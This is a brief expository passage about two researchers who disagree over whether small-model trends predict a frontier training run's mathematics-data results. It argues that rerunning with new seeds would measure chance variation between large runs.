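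Two researchers might accept every published fact about a frontier run and still disagree about the mathematics data. One believes that trends in small models continue at full size, so she finds the matching forecast persuasive. The other remains unsure because he believes chance differences between large runs may be bigger than anyone has measured. They could argue for years about whether the run was an experiment, but a second full-size run with a new seed would give them a first measurement of how much large runs differ by chance, and several more would give them a reasonable estimate.
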